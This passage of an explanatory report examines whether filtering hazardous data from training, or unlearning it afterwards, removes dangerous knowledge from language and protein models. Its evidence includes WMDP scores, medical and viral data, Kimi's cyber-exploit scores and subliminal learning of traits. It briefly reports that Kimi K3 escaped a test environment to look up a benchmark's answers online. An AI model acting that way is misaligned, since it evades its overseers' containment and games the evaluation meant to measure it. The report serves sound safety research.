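They then trained pairs of medium-sized models on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is a drop of only 2.9 points, but a model that knew nothing would still get 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. The filter removed

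$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

of that lead. In terms of the earlier correction for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from 11.6% to 7.7%, which is also a drop of a third. The same calculation for the weak filter of O'Brien and colleagues gives 50% on the multiple-choice version and 84% on the cloze version.

The 33% reduction is approximate. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The figure also comes from one of several thresholds they tried, so it may slightly overstate the filter's effect. On the other hand, some of the 8.7 points may come from clues in the answer options, which no filter could remove. If these clues added three points to both models' scores, the filter would have removed 2.9 of the remaining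 5.7 points, or about half of the actual knowledge.

Filtering at this threshold caused no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU or harmless chemistry and biology. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the knowledge being removed, so the threshold had to be a compromise.

The filtered model's low score is poor evidence that it lacked a dangerous capability, because the unfiltered model scored nearly as low. The filtered model also kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. That could reflect transfer from related chemistry and biology or hazardous pages that the classifier missed, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues did not establish how much of the lost performance further training or information in the prompt would restore. They suggest that future filters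 could estimate which training documents most improve hazardous-knowledge scores, regardless of topic. Such a filter might catch related text that a topic classifier lets through.

### Deleting words instead of pages

Rathi and Radford compared their token filter, which hides only the flagged words, with a filter that deletes whole documents. They used each to remove medicine from the training text while trying to preserve biology.

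They first trained models with 521 million parameters at many thresholds, deleting between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Among models that were equally bad at predicting papers in medicine, the forget domain, those with token filtering were better at predicting papers in biology, a neighbouring subject.

To measure how much medical ability a filter removed, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has a medical loss of $L$, and an unfiltered model reaches $L$ with compute $C_0(L)$, then

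$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

This is the source of the 7,000-fold slowdown for token removal and the 30-fold slowdown for document filtering. Both figures are for models with 1.8 billion parameters, and smaller models had smaller slowdowns.

Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a far smaller difference in loss. If ten times as much compute lowers an unfiltered model's loss by 11%, a 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model's loss is 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown means that it is 19% higher. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to depend on extending a trend line. Compute for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, used about one 870th of the compute of the largest. An unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th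 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series.

Loss isn't quite a fair measure, because loss masking acts on it directly, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on medical exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian entrance exams and the American licensing exam. Their scores in other subjects didn't fall noticeably, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

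Written answers showed differences between the models that were mostly not visible in their exam scores. A test can't measure how much more one model knows than another when both score near chance. Models with token filtering answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering did less damage. The answers were often fluent but made no sense. One model called bone cysts "a type of bacteria", and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. The models could use medical words from the questions, but almost always did so wrongly.

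These written answers are better evidence of a missing capability than WMDP scores are, because the models had to produce something useful without options to choose from. They are also evidence against transfer from adjacent data, since the models had read plenty of biology and still couldn't work out much medicine. But the models were small, and unfiltered models of this size aren't good at medicine either. The filter also removed an entire field, which leaves far less related text than removing a niche topic would.

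### When the labels are wrong

The strength of these results depends on how well the classifier labels the text. Rathi and Radford made their labels worse on purpose, by taking the output of their best token classifier and flipping some of the labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. If a share $r$ of its labels is flipped, the error rate becomes

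$$0.11(1-r)+0.89r,$$

so flipping one label in ten raises it to about 19%. At the low end, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Once the labels were already poor, further errors made less difference.

Letting through a little more medical text had a sharp effect, which suggests that the remaining medical knowledge came more from missed medical text than from biology and other harmless text, at least in models with up to 521 million parameters. If harmless text had been the main source, the extra medical text shouldn't have mattered much. The experiment doesn't rule out some transfer from harmless text, since even the best labels left some medical text in the collection.

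As at Anthropic, the classifier with the better test score didn't make the better filter. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on the coarser task of labeling whole documents, and the token classifier had 0.89 on labeling individual tokens, but the token filter removed far more medical ability.

Developers with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. The filter then deletes nearly all the medical text along with much of the harmless text, and a large enough model can relearn most of the harmless material from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, although aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything else. The approach assumes that models need more examples to relearn hazardous knowledge than harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford warn that this assumption may fail for very capable models, which might learn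 a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

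## What do protein models show about learning from neighbouring data?

The experiments on text could not show how much a filtered model learned from hazardous pages the classifier missed and how much it learned from related pages the researchers kept. Protein language models make these two sources easier to tell apart. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. Researchers train a model by hiding some letters in millions of these strings and having it fill them in. The model learns which amino acids tend to occur together and which changes a protein can tolerate.

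### Deleting a branch of life

Protein databases record which organism each protein came from, so a developer can remove viruses by deleting every protein filed under them, without using a classifier to identify what looks hazardous. This method has no equivalent of the virology review that stays in a text dataset because it scores just under the classifier's threshold.

Researchers can also measure how close the remaining data is to what they deleted. Proteins with a common ancestor (homologues) usually have similar strings of letters, so software can find them by comparing the strings. After deleting the viral proteins, researchers can then delete their close relatives from bacteria, plants and animals to see how much difference the relatives made.

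Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), did this in October 2026. They started with a dataset of 49.5 million proteins, each representing a cluster of similar proteins, and made four filtered versions of it. Each filter in the table removes everything that the filter above it removes.

| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
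|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and so on) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

A protein counted as a close relative if at least 30% of its letters matched those of a viral protein, over at least 80% of the length of both. These relatives outnumbered the viral proteins by more than four to one. Every filter left more distant relatives in the training data.

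### Twenty-three models, three tests

Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models. They trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million and 650 million parameters on all five datasets, and models with 3 billion parameters only on the unfiltered data and the two most heavily filtered versions. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. They did only one training run for each combination of model size and dataset, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

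They tested the models in three ways:

- **Language modelling.** They hid one amino acid at a time in proteins kept out of training and measured the model's loss, in units called nats. A loss that is 0.1 nats higher means that the model typically gives the right amino acid a probability about 10% lower.
- **Mutation prediction.** They had the model rank mutations by how plausible it found them, and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. There were 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on others.
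- **Contact prediction.** They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds. They fitted it on 20 non-viral proteins, then tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and 1,403 comparable non-viral ones.

### What the relatives were worth

The table shows how much filtering raised the loss on viral proteins, in nats.

| Parameters | Removing all viruses | Further increase from removing relatives |
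|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 |

The increase from removing relatives could be chance for the two smallest models, but for the largest it is a third of the total increase of 0.259 nats. So if a developer deletes only the viral proteins, a model of that size partly compensates for the deletion by learning from adjacent data, in this case the proteins' relatives.

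Relatives mattered even more for contact prediction. At 650 million parameters, removing viruses lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.7 percentage points, and removing the relatives as well lowered it by 3.6 points. That makes sense, because proteins with a common ancestor tend to fold into similar shapes.

Viruses sometimes leave genes behind in their hosts' genomes, so some of the "relatives" may be viral proteins labelled as belonging to another organism. Those would be data the filter missed rather than neighbouring data. Biological labels separate the two more clearly than a text classifier does, but not perfectly.

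Filtering appeared to have little effect on non-viral proteins overall, where loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size. But that average could hide some damage to the relatives, the non-viral proteins closest to viruses. They are only about 4% of non-viral proteins, so in a random sample, a rise of 0.15 nats on all of them would raise the average by only 0.006.

### A third of the improvement

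Larger models are usually better at predicting the effects of mutations. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained with all viruses removed, it rose by 0.071, so they gained

$$\frac{0.071}{0.196}\approx 36\%$$

of the unfiltered model's improvement. On non-viral proteins they gained 99%.

These models were never trained on proteins labelled as viral, so the 36% must have come almost entirely from other proteins, including the close relatives, which this filter left in. The 36% is a share of the improvement that came with size, not of everything a model knows about viruses. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%.

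Some kinds of knowledge seem to transfer better than others. In the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of how well a mutated viral protein works more than predictions of how stable it is. Stability depends on how chains of amino acids hold together, which is much the same in all proteins. Knowledge of stability therefore meets the conditions for proxy learning well, because a model can learn it from nearly any protein and use it to predict nearly any other. How well a viral protein works depends more on what that particular virus does. But only six of the viral datasets measured stability, so this difference could partly reflect which proteins they happened to cover.

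The damage was also uneven across virus families. At 3 billion parameters, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss among the families with enough test proteins to judge. It was also the only family where mutation prediction clearly got worse, falling by an average of 0.342 over six datasets. The average fall over all 31 datasets was 0.124, so the average for the other 25 was about 0.07.

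Neighbouring data did not necessarily make up for the deletion in all the other families, because deleting a family's proteins could not make a model much worse if it had learned little about that family. The unfiltered model was best at predicting the family that suffered most, and filtering generally did more damage where the unfiltered model had been better. ESM-2 models are also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so filtering might have done more damage to a stronger design.

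### Does one family stand in for another?

The narrow filters help answer this because they deleted some virus families and kept others. At 650 million parameters, the damage was mostly limited to the deleted families. The exceptions were mainly families with few test proteins, where the estimates are unreliable.

This shows that a model with plenty of data on one family gains little from data on another, but it doesn't quite rule out that the second family could replace the first if the first were missing. To find out, we need to check whether keeping the other viruses helped the model on the deleted families.

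Keeping hundreds of thousands of other viral proteins and nearly two million relatives in the training data made up for only a modest part of the damage from removing the human-infecting families. On most proteins from those families, removing every virus raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.361 nats. Removing every virus and all the relatives raised it by only 0.098 nats more than removing just the human-infecting families did, so most of the damage came from removing those families' own proteins.

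The same pattern appears across all viral proteins. The widest filter deleted 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. These comparisons stop at 650 million parameters because Maiwald and colleagues didn't train a larger model with either narrow filter.

### Learning from permitted measurements

A model might also have useful knowledge that doesn't show in its default predictions. Maiwald and colleagues further trained their largest models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, then tested them on 18 sets of viral measurements. The filtered model had originally been trained without viruses or their close relatives.

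| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.257 | 0.305 |
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 |

Training on permitted data closed only about a fifth of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, reducing it from 0.116 to 0.091. The filtered model gained 0.073, which is 63% of the original gap, but the unfiltered model also gained 0.048 when trained in the same way.

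The 63% is the relevant figure for whether a filtered model can approach a fixed level of ability without any viral measurements. The remaining 0.091 is how far the filtered model still trails the unfiltered one when both get the same training. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to predict mutation effects in general, since the unfiltered model gained from the training too. On a second benchmark, with viral proteins unrelated to those in the first, the filtered model closed 33% of the original gap and ended up 0.123 behind.

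Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models relied on data from the target family to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalise from other families. This is compatible with the evidence of partial transfer. The models learned something about viruses from neighbouring proteins, particularly about structure, but those proteins were a poor replacement for the deleted ones. Otherwise, filtering would have done little damage even where the unfiltered model was strong.

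More training might make the replacement look even worse, because at 650 million parameters, the gap on viral proteins between the unfiltered model and the most heavily filtered one was still growing when training ended. But Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may work less well for models that look up related proteins when they make a prediction. Their tests measure ability on viral proteins, and nobody can reliably convert that into a risk of harm.

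Even when transfer is weak, filtering can be undone. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that someone could restore the lost performance for under 80 dollars of computing, so it calls the method effective and selective "but not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for releasing their models' weights.

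### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Two well-known open-weight models rely on exclusions of this kind, but such precautions are rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of the biological models it examined, not counting large language models.

ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the model's developers removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do. Maiwald and colleagues report that the exclusion substantially worsened the model's mutation predictions for viral proteins but had little effect on those for other proteins.

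Filtering reduced the accuracy of structure predictions much less. ESM3-open's developers compared it with an unfiltered model trained with the same amount of computing. On viral proteins whose structures they had removed from the training data, the filtered model's average accuracy was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unfiltered model's was 0.60. As with stability, a model can evidently learn much of what it needs to know about the shapes of viral proteins from other proteins.

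Evo 2 is trained on DNA instead of proteins, and its larger version has 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The finished model was poor at predicting the excluded genomes. Its scores correlated with laboratory measurements of how well mutated bacterial and human proteins work, but not with those for proteins from human viruses. When the developers tried to generate proteins from human viruses with it, the results were "effectively random".

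Taken alone, those results suggest almost no transfer, even from the bacterial viruses that stayed in the data. But Brixi and colleagues warned that later training might get around the exclusion. An independent evaluation, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), tested the 7-billion-parameter version's internal representations and output on modelling viral sequences, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting virulence. Wei, Siegel and Henderson summarise the findings in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*: the excluded knowledge was easy to recover, and in some cases filtering had never fully removed it.

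Knowledge that remained after filtering could have come from neighbouring data, but this evaluation can't show how much the model learned that way. A signal inside the model might reflect general features of genomes that happen to help with viruses, and the model may not use it by default. There is also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same problem with another evaluation, in which some of Evo 2's capabilities improved after further training. They point out that nobody can say how much of the lost ability returned without knowing how well an unfiltered version would have done.

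## Do more capable models rebuild what was removed?

A model can work out deleted knowledge from the remaining text only if it can connect the clues, so a more capable model might recover knowledge that a weaker one can't. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this ability in *Connecting the Dots*. They were concerned with cases where a developer deletes every direct statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves hints scattered across many documents.

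### A city known only by its distances

In one of their tasks, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short documents that gave the distances between real cities and a place called City 50337. The documents never gave its real name or described it.

Three distances are enough to identify a place. Suppose one document puts an unnamed city about 5,800 km from New York, which leaves a circle of possible locations. A second puts it 6,500 km from Nairobi, and the two circles cross at only two points. A third puts it 8,200 km from Beijing, which rules out one of those points and leaves Paris.

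After this training, the models could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it is in. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the models didn't write out reasoning. Training had rewarded learning the location because it makes every distance easier to predict. In other tasks, models trained only on the results of coin flips could report that a coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

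GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5, which fits the idea that more capable models recover more of what was removed. But success was uneven, and GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with complicated patterns.

The task was also easier than recovering filtered knowledge would be. The fine-tuning documents contained little except clues, whereas the clues in real pretraining data would be spread among billions of unrelated sentences. The models also only had to attach a new label to Paris, which they already knew well from pretraining, but a thorough filter would have removed the documents about Paris too.

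Models are worse at combining facts when they can't write out their reasoning. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. The model did no better than chance when it had to say immediately where the person's spouse was born, but it could often answer correctly if it reasoned step by step. A later version of the paper found that models could combine an invented fact with one they knew from pretraining, even without writing out their reasoning.

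Newer models routinely reason at length before they answer, so they are better able to connect facts such as Carlos's party and Susan's address. They make these connections at the time of use, so an auditor who allows only short answers could miss them.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Information can also get past a filter in text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers also deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

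The explanation lies in the weights. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a model's output for an input $x$, treated as a single number for simplicity. The student starts with weights $\theta_0$. The teacher has weights $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that gave it the trait. If $g$ is the gradient of the output at $\theta_0$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $g\cdot\Delta$. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

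$$\delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2\ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights against the change that gave the teacher its trait, and it usually moves them a little way along it. This is true whatever $x$ is about.

The argument holds only if both models start from the same weights. Otherwise, the difference between their outputs mostly reflects their different starting points, and the square disappears. Accordingly, the numbers had no such effect when the teacher and student came from unrelated model families.

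A developer who filters the data and trains from scratch starts from new random weights, so text written by an older, unfiltered model should carry little hazardous knowledge by this route. The risk is greater if a developer removes knowledge from a model and then trains it on text written by the original, because the two models have similar weights. But most of Cloud and colleagues' experiments tested preferences and behaviour, not technical facts. The experiment closest to testing a skill used a small image network, which learned to classify more than half of handwritten digits correctly by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise.

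### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering to prevent misuse in chemical and biological weapons production. Wei acknowledged that filtering is appealing because, if a model contains little knowledge of a dangerous topic, the company needn't worry about users getting around the model's refusals or thieves taking its weights.

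But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could improve those results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to help less as models increasingly use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had tried to filter that kind of data too, but this had not given it enough assurance. Wei favoured the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers and are easier to update.

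We would expect narrow filtering to have small effects if models rebuilt the missing knowledge from neighbouring science, but Wei gave no figures and didn't say that this was the cause. The effects would also be small if the filter missed a lot of hazardous text, or if the test mostly measured general chemistry and biology. It's also unclear what counts as small. The filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic lowered the WMDP score by only 2.9 points, but that was a third of the model's lead over chance.

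Kyle O'Brien, replying in a personal capacity, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before drawing conclusions. O'Brien asked how much the dangerous capabilities had fallen compared with related harmless ones, whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, and whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones from the same field, which had mattered in O'Brien's own experiments. It was unclear whether Anthropic had used textbook-style questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

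O'Brien agreed that simple filters will struggle to be precise, but suggested a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer could train one filtered model for nearly all users, then train a copy on the deleted material for registered specialists. O'Brien also pointed out that Anthropic can prefer other safeguards because it keeps its weights private. Anyone can switch those safeguards off in an open-weight model.

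It is hard to tell how much filtering Anthropic has applied to its released models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) mentions deduplication and classification among its data-cleaning methods, but this is too general to show what hazardous text, if any, the company removed. A participant in an online discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic filtered some weapons-related text from Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the ability level at which its safety policy requires stricter protections (ASL-3). The finished model was not conclusively below that level, and Anthropic released it with the stricter protections.

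Wei and O'Brien were partly answering different questions. O'Brien's experiments measured how much less a filtered model knew than an unfiltered one. Anthropic needed to know whether the filtered model was safe enough in absolute terms, with tools available. A filter can make a model know much less than an unfiltered one without making it safe enough, especially when the model is very capable.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

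The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a comparison for a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 1,500 times as many as the largest model in Rathi and Radford's experiments. It uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to the Russian news report *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026).

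Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

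Moonshot curbed the model's hacking ability because it planned to release the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

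The removal applied only to training after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company had released in July, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The removal is therefore a weaker intervention than filtering before pretraining, and the result can't show how well a model would do if it had never been trained on the security material.

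Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished in-house test based on real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint. It has up to three attempts to write a working exploit in a sealed environment and retrieve a hidden string. The table gives the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column is inferred from the percentages.

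| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |

All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, though they would also fit one of 42 or 63. If there are 21, the scores of K3.1 Pro with and without the removal differ by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and their results differed on only two tasks, the version without the removal would do better on both a quarter of the time. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is much too large to be luck of this kind.

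The removal also moved K3.1 Pro from one task above the DeepSeek model to one task below it. This matters because Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. According to Maier, Moonshot says that closed models available to the public for three months or longer are still ahead of K3.1 Pro.

### Outside tests of Kimi

Outside tests confirm that the Kimi models improved greatly, but they don't isolate the effect of the removal. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's Cyber Index, K3 scored 41% and K3.1 Pro scored 64%. On a separate test of software security, the score rose from 58% to 95%. A version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57% on the index, below K3.1 Pro, though it scored above K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

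Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro before the weights came out. They can now be downloaded from Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Outside researchers can test the model as they like, but to measure what the removal did, they would also need the version trained without the removal.

In July, government testers from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly evaluated K3 on 41 tasks about flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, counting partial progress, but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome. The most capable models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

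K3's similar scores of 32% there and 33.3% on Moonshot's test measure different things. Moonshot counts a task as solved only if the model achieves arbitrary code execution, which K3 did on a third of the tasks. Moonshot's tasks, or the conditions in which it ran them, must have been considerably easier for K3. Antipov notes that the test had no strict limits on time or the amount of text the model could produce, and warns against applying the 81% to real attacks.

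### Where the remaining skill came from

Moonshot attributes the remaining skill to general progress in programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions. This would be a clear case of transfer from adjacent data. A programmer who can trace how a large program handles its memory has learned much of what an attacker needs, and no filter can remove that knowledge without making the model worse at coding.

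The improvement over K3 supports this explanation. K3 already had the knowledge from its pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks, so that knowledge can't account for the improvement. Something in the later training raised the score by 47.7 points after Moonshot had removed the security data.

But the model may have improved without rebuilding any missing knowledge. General training may have taught it to work patiently, run code and correct its mistakes, which would have helped it use what security knowledge it already had from pretraining. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some security material, and the test gives the model the flawed code and a hint. The published scores can't separate these causes.

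K3's low score may also exaggerate the improvement. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on an Anthropic model's outputs. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, so such outputs would contain a lot of general programming and very little on attacks. If this happened, K3 would have been unusually bad at exploiting flaws for a model that could program so well, and further training might have raised its score quickly. The Decoder offers this only as a possible explanation for K3's weak results.

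An agent may also find what it needs during the task. Constantin mentions that K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing knowledge from the weights does not prevent this, and Wei raised the same problem about tools.

### A wider gap and a higher score

The Kimi result seems to conflict with the controlled experiments. In Rathi and Radford's study of medical text and Maiwald and colleagues' study of proteins, filtering did more damage to larger models than to smaller ones, which suggests that filtering works better as models grow. Yet K3.1 Pro is far better at exploiting software than its predecessor, even with the security data removed.

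The findings don't conflict, because filtered models can improve with size while falling further behind unfiltered ones. In the protein study, as models got larger, filtered ones improved at predicting viral mutations only about a third as much as unfiltered ones did. The gap therefore widened, but the largest filtered model still predicted the mutations better than the smallest filtered model.

Rathi and Radford's slowdown can be treated in the same way. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has a slowdown of $S(C)$, it does as well on the removed subject as an unfiltered model trained with

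$$E(C)=\frac{C}{S(C)}.$$

Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute, and this raises the slowdown from 10 to 50. $E$ still rises from $1/10$ to $100/50=2$ units of compute, a factor of 20, so the filtered model improves considerably. It would stop improving only if the slowdown grew as fast as the compute. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't guarantee that a large filtered model is safe.

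We can apply the same distinction to Kimi by asking how much of the improvement over K3 the removal prevented. Without it, the score would have risen by $90.5-33.3=57.2$ points. With it, the score rose by 47.7. So the removal took away

$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3}=\frac{9.5}{57.2}\approx 17\%$$

of the improvement and left the other 83%.

Percentage points may understate the effect because the scores are close to the maximum. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. An alternative measure that allows for this is the odds of success, which is the number of tasks solved for each one failed. The odds were 0.5 for K3, 9.5 for K3.1 Pro without the removal and 4.25 for the released model. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the improvement that the removal prevented is

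$$\frac{\ln(9.5/4.25)}{\ln(9.5/0.5)}\approx 27\%.$$

Moonshot launched the two models 14 weeks apart. If its models had improved steadily over that time, the removal would have set the released one back by 17% to 27% of those 14 weeks, or roughly two to four weeks. This gives a rough sense of how quickly general improvement can make up for a narrow removal, but progress may not have been steady, and the measured effect may amount to only two tasks.

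The Kimi figures can't show whether the gap grows as models become more capable. Moonshot published only one comparison with and without the removal, and no version of K3 has the same data removed. K3 and K3.1 Pro are also the same size and differ in their later training, whereas the controlled studies varied model size. Those studies removed entire fields before training began, which leaves a model far less to build on than K3.1 Pro had.

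O'Brien wrote in the reply to Wei that two research groups, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. The most useful study would train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and test them on complete tasks as well as facts. A company with Moonshot's resources could do much the same in a single training run by repeating its comparison at several points as the model's coding improves.

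## Does removing knowledge after training leave less behind?

A filtered model can benefit from reconstructing deleted knowledge if that knowledge would help it predict the remaining text. Removing the knowledge after training avoids this in principle, because the model can learn from the hazardous text itself instead of relying on proxies. The insurer's remedy likewise fits the model with age included and then fixes age at its average, which removed the proxy effect completely in the simple linear example. Unlearning can only work as well if it removes the knowledge instead of blocking access to it.

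### How RMU works

Much of the research on unlearning tests representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. RMU scrambles these lists for hazardous text:

1. The developer collects hazardous text and ordinary text. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind WMDP's questions as the hazardous text and encyclopedia articles as the ordinary text.
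2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
3. The developer chooses one layer and a fixed random target for it, $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $c$ sets the size.
4. Further training moves the layer's output towards the target on hazardous text, and keeps it close to the frozen copy's output on ordinary text.

If $h(t)$ is the chosen layer's output for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the frozen copy's, the two losses are

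$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{hazardous}}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{ordinary}}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2.$$

The forget loss is smallest when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless list. Later layers then receive no usable information about the text, so the model can't continue it sensibly. Together, the losses train the model to process hazardous text differently from ordinary text. Training needs to change only the chosen layer and the two before it.

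Later work, including *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), describes the random target. When Li and colleagues instead used a novice's internal activity as the target, the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. This removed 89% of the model's lead over chance in biology, compared with 50% for O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter on the multiple-choice test, although the models and the selection of questions differed.

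By that measure, unlearning leaves less behind than filtering does. But it was not very precise, and the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology text that might have protected such knowledge, but unlearning worked better without it. They instead used text on quite different subjects so that the model wouldn't relearn what they were removing. This suggests that ordinary biology was already acting as a proxy.

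### Facts that come back

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would be the same had the fact been different, apart from random variation in training. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the training text would contain the later date and the original model's weights would be slightly different, so unlearning must eliminate that difference to remove the date.

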